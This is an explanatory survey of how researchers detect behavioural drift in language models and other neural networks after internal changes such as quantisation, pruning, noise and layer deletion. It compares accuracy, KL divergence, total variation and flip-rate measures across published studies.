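# Detecting behavioural drift in neural networks under internal perturbation

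## What internal perturbation and behavioural drift are

An internal perturbation is a change made inside a trained neural network. It can alter the weights (the numbers learned in training), the activations (the numbers the network computes for each input) or the arithmetic that produces the activations. Rewording a question changes the input, so it is not an internal perturbation. Behavioural drift is a systematic difference between the outputs of the changed and original networks on the same inputs. Drift deserves study because large networks can still produce grammatical, plausible text after considerable damage, even though some of their answers have changed.

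Researchers have damaged networks on purpose for decades. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice lesioned small networks, which then made errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. Roll, Kries and colleagues did much the same to modern language models in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). Engineers also alter networks so that they run on cheaper hardware, by storing their numbers in fewer bits. Other changes are accidental, such as arithmetic errors from a faulty chip.

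### How a transformer arrives at the next token

Most recent work concerns transformer language models, the type behind today's chatbots. These models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A separate step, the decoder, selects one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

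Each token position starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table of weights. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions to the current one, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The numbers just after the non-linear function are the MLP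 neurons.

For a sense of scale, the language part of LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about pictures, has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. Its residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide, and its vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a small example of attention with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please". At the last position, a head compares a query vector with a key vector from each of the three positions. Softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, converts the three match scores into weights of 31%, 44% and 25%. The head's output is the average of the three value vectors, weighted by these percentages, so the vector at "please" now also carries information about refunds and orders.

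Because every part adds to the stream, the final scores are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a decomposition which, setting aside the rescaling steps known as layer normalisation, amounts to

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum \text{attention head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\, W_U$$

Here $x$ is the starting vector of the last token, and $W_U$ is a weight matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are the raw scores. Damage to a component affects the output by changing that component's term in the sum and possibly the terms of all later components, which read from the altered stream.

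Softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. Greedy decoding, which most software offers as "temperature 0", always takes the top token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 this agent would do something other than look up the order in about a third of runs.

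The margin is the gap in log probability between the first and second choice, here 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15. Under greedy decoding, a perturbation changes this token only if it makes another token the most probable. If that token is the second choice, the agent escalates the case instead of looking up the order. Both seem like sensible next steps, so nobody would notice the change from the output alone. Everything the model writes afterwards also depends on the new token.

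### Kinds of internal perturbation

| Kind | What changes | An everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's output becomes zero, an average, or a value from another input | A researcher switches off one attention head to see which abilities suffer |
| Noise injection | Weights or activations gain random numbers of a stated size | Dropout, a routine training technique, randomly zeroes some activations |
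| Quantisation | Numbers keep fewer bits | A hobbyist downloads a 4-bit copy of an open model to run on a laptop |
| Pruning | Some weights become zero for good | A company shrinks a model to fit on a phone |
| Hardware fault | A processor or memory cell returns a wrong number | A worn chip in a data centre occasionally multiplies wrongly and raises no error |
| Deliberate tampering | Someone alters the model to change its behaviour | An insider replaces the file of weights before an update |

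These kinds of perturbation overlap. Dropout, for example, can be classed as either noise or random ablation, and it is normally applied only during training. The kinds also differ in how many values they change and by how much. Quantisation changes nearly every weight slightly, whereas a hardware fault can change a single number enormously.

People who use a model through an API, the interface by which their software sends it requests, rarely learn which of these has happened. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why a provider's model might change without notice. Some are commercial, such as using a quantised copy to save money, others are technical, such as new GPU software, and a few are malicious. The list also includes changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. In three incidents in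 2025, users of the Grok chatbot on X received a version with a modified system prompt. This changes the input, so it is not an internal perturbation, although its effects on the outputs might look much the same to a user.

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. It changes weights, often all of them, but unlike damage, it moves them in a direction that improves performance on those examples. Researchers of drift use fine-tuning mostly as a source of changes of known strength. For the TinyChange benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five models. Some copies were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with each step using a single conversation. Others had lost anywhere from about a thousandth of their weights to all of them, or had gained random noise over a similarly wide range. Researchers can use these copies to find the smallest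 change that a detection method still catches.

### Drift and breakdown

Breakdown is damage that is obvious from the output: gibberish, endless repetition or a crash. A picture-naming experiment shows how it differs from drift. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA 1.6 the 175 pictures from a clinical test for people who have lost language after a stroke, with the prompt "What is shown in this image? Provide a single word answer." The undamaged model named 158 pictures correctly. They then added noise to the weights of one layer at a time and showed the model those 158 pictures again.

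If the picture shows a butterfly, the unchanged answer is "butterfly", a fluent but different answer is "moth", and a broken answer is "flitterfly", which is not a word. The paper uses these words to illustrate its categories of error, and they are not logged outputs. Anyone can reject "flitterfly" without seeing the picture, but they can only tell that "moth" is wrong by checking it against the picture or the undamaged model's answer.

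*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026), a follow-up on the same model, suggests that the two kinds of failure lie on one scale. It measured how flat the probability distribution over tokens was behind each type of answer, using an index that is near 0 when one token holds almost all the probability and 1 when every token is equally likely. The index was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for wrong words with a related meaning, 0.59 for unrelated real words and 0.83 for invented words with no resemblance to the right one. Flatness changed smoothly with the strength of the noise. But even the mildest noise had a standard deviation 1.1 times the size of the weight, enough to reverse the sign of nearly one in five affected weights. The smooth change was therefore found under severe damage to one layer, and slight damage across a whole model could have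 a different effect.

The size of the model matters as well. Roll and colleagues zeroed between a quarter and all of one weight matrix in models with about a billion weights. The damaged models wandered off topic, wrote unclear sentences or fell into repetition loops, yet roughly four in ten responses showed none of the symptoms on the researchers' checklist. In a model with seven billion weights, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The checklist covers signs of language impairment, so a response without symptoms could still contain a changed answer.

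A poorly chosen test can also make breakdown look like mild drift. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a very small number of weights to zero in the open model OLMo-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.6 to about 42,000. Its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The test compares the model's scores for four ready-made answers, so the model never has to write a sentence. Similar edits to five other models had no measurable effect, though the edits may have missed the weights that mattered.

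"Drift" also refers to two other phenomena. One is concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct outputs in the data changes while the model stays the same. For example, a spam filter gets worse when spammers change their tactics.

The concept of representational drift comes from neuroscience. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the internal representation of a task without any change in performance on that task. In rodents, for example, the response of individual neurons to a familiar place can shift over days or weeks while the animal behaves as before. These changes accumulate, unlike the effects of passing noise, and they differ from learning and forgetting because performance stays steady. The paper argues that artificial networks could show the same effect if they kept training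 on new tasks without losing old ones. This complicates detecting behavioural drift from a model's internals, because altered activations do not prove that any answer has changed.

### The reference model and its own variation

To show that a perturbation caused drift, researchers need to compare the perturbed model with a reference, which is the same model without the perturbation. A change in behaviour counts as drift even if it corrects an error the reference makes. Researchers also need to know how much the reference's behaviour varies from run to run, which is often more than people expect.

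Sampling is an obvious reason for a model to answer the same prompt differently, but answers can also vary without it. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, through OpenAI's API, and to a local copy of llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. At temperature 0, where sampling plays no part, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs was still 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. With 30 runs, 0.24 means about seven different texts, and identical outputs would give 0.03. The measure counts any change of wording, including harmless paraphrase. Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it is not drift from a reference, because nobody had altered the models.

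The variation at temperature 0 begins with rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, gives the example of a computer that keeps three significant digits, so it rounds the sum of 1230 and 23.4 from 1253.4 to 1250. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

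The order in which a GPU adds numbers changes mostly because of traffic on the server. To save time, servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how GPU programs split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. A user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other requests arrive at that moment. A server that receives exactly the same batch twice returns exactly the same numbers, which is evidence against the more common explanation that parallel GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order.

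The number format affects how large these differences are. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems with two GPUs. The top token's probability had a standard deviation of about 0.0054 in BF16 and 0.0006 in FP16.

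Such amounts rarely matter, since the highest logit normally stays highest. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the text can then diverge. In He's experiment, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true.

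When He substituted GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. Most commercial services run without such routines, so their variation has to be measured. In the Feynman experiment, the most frequent text appeared only 78 times in 1,000. Two runs of that unchanged model would therefore differ more than nine times in ten, and a researcher who compared one text from before a modification with one from after it would probably report drift even if the modification had done nothing. Researchers can avoid this error by first comparing the unchanged model with itself, which is called a null test.

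## Why average scores can hide changed answers

Researchers who know how much a reference model varies by itself must still choose what to measure, and they usually choose accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose that a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that damage then turns 60 of its right answers wrong and 55 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69.5%, although 115 answers have changed between right and wrong. Accuracy also doesn't reflect any changes from one wrong answer to another.

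A real model behaved much like this example. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which score responses so that software can pick the better one. They stored the weights of a small reward model at 4-bit precision and tested it on 2,985 pairs of responses. Accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, but the model reversed its preference on 119 pairs (4%), 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

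Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, put the arithmetic into one line:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ (the volume) is the number whose correctness changed, and $f$ (the direction) is the share of those changes that are improvements. In the first example, $V$ is 115 and $f$ is 55/115, or 0.478, so the score changes by −5/1,000. When $f$ is close to one half, the score barely changes even when $V$ is large.

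Gains and losses can nearly balance, even though the model has 700 right answers to lose and only 300 wrong ones to correct, if wrong answers change more readily. In the example, 8.6% of the right answers became wrong, while 18.3% of the wrong answers became right. Shewale and colleagues found a similar difference in their reward models, where close comparisons that the model had originally got wrong flipped 1.5 to 3 times as often as those it had got right. But gains and losses don't always balance. When Shewale and colleagues applied a cruder 4-bit method to their smallest model, 258 preferences changed for the worse and 110 for the better, and accuracy fell by five points.

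### Churn and negative flips

Engineers met this problem before current language models existed, when they replaced one version of a classifier with the next. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the expected share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. In its example, a classifier that is 91% accurate replaces one that is 90% accurate. At best, the new classifier keeps every correct prediction and fixes an extra 1% of cases, so churn is 1%. At worst, it fixes all the old errors (10% of cases) and makes new ones on another 9%, so churn is 19%. Ten labelled disagreements are enough to show that the new classifier is better in the best case, but almost 1,000 are needed in the worst.

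The worst case is an instance of a general rule. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, here 10% plus 9%. The error rates set no matching lower limit, because two runs of a fully deterministic training program produce identical models, which have zero churn however inaccurate they are.

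In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) focus on the harmful part of churn, negative flips, which are cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips. In their example, when software that sorts a photo collection is updated, every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backwards, even if total errors have gone down. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, the rate would be 5.2%. Even an upgrade from the much older and weaker AlexNet to ResNet-152 had a negative flip rate of about 3%. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that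 researchers have more recently used negative flips to measure what language models lose in version updates and in training on human preferences.

These studies mostly compare models from separate training runs. An internal perturbation alters a single trained model, so researchers can compare the probabilities that the original and perturbed copies assign to every token at each position, as well as their final answers.

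### Definitions of the measures

Accuracy and perplexity describe one model at a time. With $y_i$ for the right answer to question $i$, $\hat y_i$ for the model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

For an existing text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$,

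$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Like accuracy, perplexity can hide changes because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. If a model gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.4 each, its perplexity on them is 2.5. If damage changes those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the perplexity is still 2.5.

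The other three measures compare a changed model with its reference. At position $t$, let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the reference gives to token $v$, and $q_t(v)$ the probability that the changed model gives to it after the same preceding text. Then

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\big[\log p_t(v)-\log q_t(v)\big]$$

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\big|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\big|$$

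$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{top token of } p_t \neq \text{top token of } q_t\big]$$

KL divergence averages the log ratio of each token's probabilities under the reference and the changed model, giving most weight to tokens that are likely under the reference. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit, so a single token can dominate the average if it is plausible under the reference but has almost no probability under the changed model.

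Total variation (TV) ranges from 0 to 1. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) describe it as the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A TV of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability has moved to different tokens.

The flip rate above counts tokens, but a flip rate can also count whole answers. Definitions of the answer-level rate vary. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts only answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, whereas churn also includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

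The measures can give very different results for the same model. Qamar and colleagues stored Teuken-7B, an open language model, in 4 bits and tested it on questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The total variation was 0.56. It was much larger partly because it covers every token that could follow the prompt, while the answer depends on which of the ready-made options the model gives the higher probability. Qamar and colleagues also prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation. For instance, if a damaged model moves probability from "big" to "large", the token distribution changes, but the probability of the answer stays the same if both words count as one answer.

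### Why the margin decides

A second example shows why the same shift in probability changes one decision but not another. Each distribution below covers three possible tokens. In both cases, damage moves 0.03 of probability from the first token to the second.

| | Near tie | Clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before | 0.48, 0.44, 0.08 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Probabilities after | 0.45, 0.47, 0.08 | 0.87, 0.09, 0.04 |
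| Total variation | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence (nats) | about 0.002 | about 0.006 |
| Lead of the first token before (nats) | 0.09 | 2.71 |
| Lead of the first token after (nats) | −0.04 | 2.27 |
| Top token | changes | stays the same |

The leading token stayed ahead in the case with three times the KL divergence, even though its lead shrank by 0.44 nats, compared with 0.13 in the near tie. It stayed ahead because its lead was 2.71 nats at the start. The lead in the near tie was only 0.09 nats, so the smaller shift was enough to reverse it.

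Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap in probability between the first and second tokens. In the near tie, the gap is 0.04, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.02, and 0.03 meets this condition. For the clear favourite, the gap is 0.84, so a flip requires at least 0.42. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a flip, because the probability may move between other tokens.

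Shewale and colleagues tested the role of margins on reward models, where the margin $m$ is the difference between the scores of two responses. They treated quantisation as random noise added to this difference. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a reversal is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. An exact tie flips half the time, a margin of one $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of two $\sigma$ flips about 2% of the time. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, between 89% and 100% of the reversals were on pairs with a margin below two $\sigma$. This also explains why small models were more fragile. With one common 4-bit format, about 25% of the comparisons made by a model with 0.6 billion weights fell within that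 range, compared with 7% for a model with 8 billion from the same series.

The bell-curve formula is only approximate. It predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. For language models that give a verdict of "A" or "B" instead of a score, it sometimes predicted far too few. For one of these models, it predicted 23.6% when the actual figure was 37.6%. Margins were still a good guide to which preferences would change, even where the formula got the number wrong.

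### From divergence to flips

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence but no flip rate. Felicio tried to work out how many changed tokens a given divergence implies, starting with an argument about small perturbations.

Suppose a perturbation shifts the logits, the model's raw scores, by amounts proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it also shifts in proportion to $\varepsilon$. KL divergence is a smooth function with a minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so to leading order it grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. At one position, this leading term is half the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its probability.

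In the near tie above, for example, if 0.015 of probability moves instead of 0.03, the first token's lead shrinks by half as much and total variation halves, but KL falls to a quarter of its value, from about 0.0020 to 0.0005.

The next step is to count flips across many positions. A token changes when its margin is smaller than the shift towards the runner-up. If the smallest margins are spread evenly, a shift twice as large reaches twice as many of them. About half of all shifts widen the margin and cause no flip. This gives

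$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

where $\rho$ is the density of margins close to zero and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$ is the average size of the shift in the margin. The flip rate is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the square root of KL. A fourfold rise in KL should roughly double the number of flips. Total variation is itself proportional to $\varepsilon$, so flips should rise in step with it, without a square root.

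To test the argument, Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. The copies came from nine families of perturbation:

- three ways of quantising weights, and one of quantising the key and value vectors that a model stores while it reads
- three ways of pruning weights
- removal of whole layers
- random noise added to the weights

The tests used five collections of text: school mathematics problems, exam questions in English, a mixture of mathematics problems and exam questions translated into Portuguese, Wikipedia passages as continued by the models, and the original Wikipedia passages. For most of the collections, the reference model first wrote its answer by greedy decoding. Each altered copy then processed the same text and gave its own probabilities at every position. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps the probabilities comparable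 by preventing an early difference in token choice from leading the two models to produce different texts.

The square-root rule held well for a single model on a single collection. Averaged over models, the fitted exponent ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 across collections, compared with 0.50 for an exact square root. All nine families followed nearly the same curve, with average deviations of at most 5.5%. This is surprising because deleting a layer and rounding every weight have little in common mechanically. The rule began to fail above about 0.25 nats, where flips grew faster than it predicts. With 2-bit weights, between 94% and 100% of tokens changed, and no such rule could apply.

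Total variation was simpler to convert to a flip rate. The ratio of the flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. If the total variation is 0.10, about one token in ten is likely to change.

The definitions don't require this ratio to be close to one. In the example with a clear favourite, total variation is 0.03 and there is no flip. The ratio is an average over many positions, and Felicio shows that it would be about one for small perturbations if only two tokens competed and margins were evenly spread. In real text, very small margins are more common than slightly larger ones, which adds flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation without changing the top token. Both effects are stronger where the model is uncertain, and they nearly cancel.

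### Why the same KL can mean different numbers of flips

Multiplying the square root of the KL divergence by a conversion factor gives the share of tokens that change. Felicio found that this factor ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across combinations of model and text. A KL of 0.04 nats, whose square root is 0.2, could therefore correspond to anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of tokens changing. Even for a single model, the factor varied 1.6- to 2.6-fold between collections of text.

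Most of this variation arises because KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the square roots are all 0.1 and their average is 0.1. In the second, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have zero, so four of the square roots are 0.5 and the average over all 100 tokens is 0.02. The number of flips is roughly proportional to this average of square roots, so the second text should have about a fifth as many flips as the first, even though the reported KL is the same.

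Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the second text. Most of their tokens are nearly certain, and a few account for most of the divergence. On mathematics, the average of the square roots was only 0.38 times the square root of the average, compared with 0.75 times on Wikipedia passages. Differences in this concentration of divergence accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor. Total variation doesn't have this problem because it involves no square root.

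KL divergence was less reliable at ranking altered copies when they came from different models and collections, which matters to anyone comparing two published results. Felicio took pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence. KL gave this wrong order in only 0.2% of pairs from one model and one collection, but in 10.8% of pairs from different models and collections. Total variation gave the wrong order in 1.3% of those mixed pairs.

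### Tests on new text and new models

Felicio also ran two tests whose predictions were registered before the data existed. One tested eight models from the main study on a new kind of text, short Python programs. For all eight, the exponent stayed within its predicted range, and so did the ratio of flips to total variation, at 0.98 to 1.05. The predicted range for that ratio was wide, 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the results is better evidence than the fact that they fell within it.

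Three predictions about KL fared badly:

- Every perturbation family was supposed to stay within 5.5% of a common curve, and this failed for all eight models. It was a demanding test, since only 38% of the original combinations would have passed it.
- A prediction of KL's conversion factor, based on how concentrated the divergence was, missed its 15% tolerance for five models.
- The relation between KL and total variation at individual tokens left its expected range for four.

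When Felicio converted KL divergence to flips, the typical family deviated by 7.5%, compared with 2.7% when converting from total variation. This comparison was not registered.

The other test used three models from outside the study, four collections of text, and both simulated quantised versions and real ones that people run. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 real versions. Some stricter criteria failed. On code, the median ratio over all versions was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, below the registered minimum of 0.99. Too many individual Mistral-Nemo copies also fell outside the expected band on code and on Wikipedia passages. Predicting flips on one collection from another gave median errors of 10% to 16% with total variation, against a registered limit of 10%, and 34% to 53% with KL. One 8-bit format produced invalid numbers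 in 10 of 12 runs, so it remained untested.

Speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation, provided a more practical check. A faster model drafts several tokens, and under greedy decoding the main model keeps them only up to the first one that differs from its own choice. The share of drafted tokens it keeps therefore depends directly on flips. In a working server, total variation predicted this share with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. KL was nearly as good on mathematics, with errors of 2.5% to 5.1%, but its errors on code were 18% to 22%.

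An independent study, *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), found a clearer limit in Laya, a model of 421 million weights that reads a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability. Rounding the model's weights gave a ratio of changed decisions to total variation of 0.92 on familiar kinds of question, close to Felicio's value. Deleting layers reduced the median ratio to 0.07. Deleting the top six of 28 layers made the probabilities much flatter but changed fewer than 1% of decisions, because the options usually stayed in the same order. Raising the temperature has a similar effect. Total variation includes this flattening, whereas a greedy choice depends only on which option is most probable.

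On public test questions unlike those in Laya's training, the ratio rose to 1.83 for rounded weights, although Khan and Tiwari had predicted less than 0.6. They suspect that small margins caused the rise but did not test this separately. Only 4% of the familiar questions had a margin below one nat, compared with 59% of the public ones, so a small shift could change far more answers on the public questions. The number of flips therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a test of easy questions can miss a perturbation that changes many answers on hard ones. For the same reason, some monitoring methods look for border inputs, where the top two tokens are almost tied.

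### What a count of flips leaves out

A flip rate does not measure how seriously the changed decisions affect the output. In the Feynman experiment, the flip from "Queens, New York" to "New York City" left the sentence true, but one changed digit in a calculation can make the final answer wrong. Felicio's measurements also cover only individual tokens. Teacher forcing supplies the same text to both models, so it cannot show how an early flip affects everything written after it.

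Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by removing its smallest weights scored 33.3 points lower than the original model, while the copy pruned with Wanda, a method that also considers the activations, scored 4.8 points higher.

Nikolić and colleagues looked for the same problem in 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small, a model for programming, using tests that included coding, mathematics and tool use. Across all versions, higher KL went with a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This pattern came mainly from badly damaged versions. Among versions close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. KL still correlated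 with how many answers changed between correct and incorrect, at 0.94 and 0.55, but had no reliable relation to whether the changes were improvements. With only 16 or 17 such versions of each model, the study could have missed a weak relation.

Whether a flip matters also depends on how the decision is used. Shewale and colleagues used their small reward model to choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The original and its 4-bit copy, whose benchmark accuracies differed by 0.03 points, chose different solutions for half of the problems, partly because of ties. The final answers differed for only 4.5% of the problems, since many candidates reached the same result. Someone who needs only the answer would rarely notice the change, but it would substantially alter a training set built from the chosen solutions.

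The same 4-bit format can make some models worse and others better. In a test with wrong solutions written to be persuasive, it made one family of reward models easier to fool, with 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones. In another family, it produced 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones.

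## Experiments that remove components

Ablation experiments show how much of a network can be removed before its outputs change. A researcher removes a component, runs the remaining network on the same inputs, and compares its outputs with those of the intact network. Some networks show little visible change after losing a whole layer, while others stop producing coherent text after losing one weight among billions.

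### Lesions in early networks

People with deep dyslexia make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and visual errors, in which they say a word that looks like the printed one. Plaut and Shallice note in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) that virtually all known patients have the same varied set of symptoms, and that researchers had little idea why. Hinton and Shallice's 1991 network, which converted a word's spelling into a pattern of numbers representing its meaning, also made both kinds of error after it was lesioned.

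The network was recurrent, meaning that it repeatedly fed its activity back into itself until it settled into a stable pattern. These stable patterns, called attractors, corresponded to word meanings. Damage can shift the boundaries between attractors, so that the network settles on a neighbouring meaning instead of the right one. The intact network made the same mixture of errors when its input was degraded, so an observer could not tell from the errors alone whether the network was damaged. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* also uses attractors to explain this result.

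Graceful degradation means that performance declines gradually as damage increases, instead of collapsing all at once. Ordinary software seldom behaves this way, since one deleted line can stop a program. In a neural network, each association is usually spread over many weights, and each weight contributes to many associations, so light damage weakens many associations slightly. This helps keep the network working, but there may be no obvious failure to alert its users to the damage.

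### Deleting whole layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two kinds of trained image classifier. In the older kind, VGG, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Deleting a block means dropping the term $f_i$ and passing $y_{i-1}$ on unchanged. When the researchers deleted any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network trained to sort small images into ten categories, its accuracy fell to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks trained on the same task, most single deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had only a modest effect. The training had not included random removal of layers, which might have prepared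 the network for these deletions.

Writing out two blocks in full suggests an explanation:

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

In a residual network with two blocks, information can pass through both, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. VGG has a single path, which any deletion breaks. Deleting 10 of the residual network's 54 blocks left about a thousandth of its paths, but its error rate was still around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. The error rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more blocks, and also as they shuffled the blocks into a different order.

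Veit and colleagues compare the paths to an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are averaged, though they acknowledge that the paths are not strictly one. The number of paths lost cannot fully explain the harm a deletion does, because every deletion removes half of the paths, yet some deletions do more harm than others. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes continuing work on the mathematics of the ensemble view.

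Transformers might also be expected to tolerate the deletion of layers, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights, and either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy, measured as the share of positions at which the top token stayed the same. The token flip rate was therefore 5% to 28%. Whether that counts as robust depends on the purpose. The models still worked without further training, but even at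 the lower rate, the top token changed at one position in twenty.

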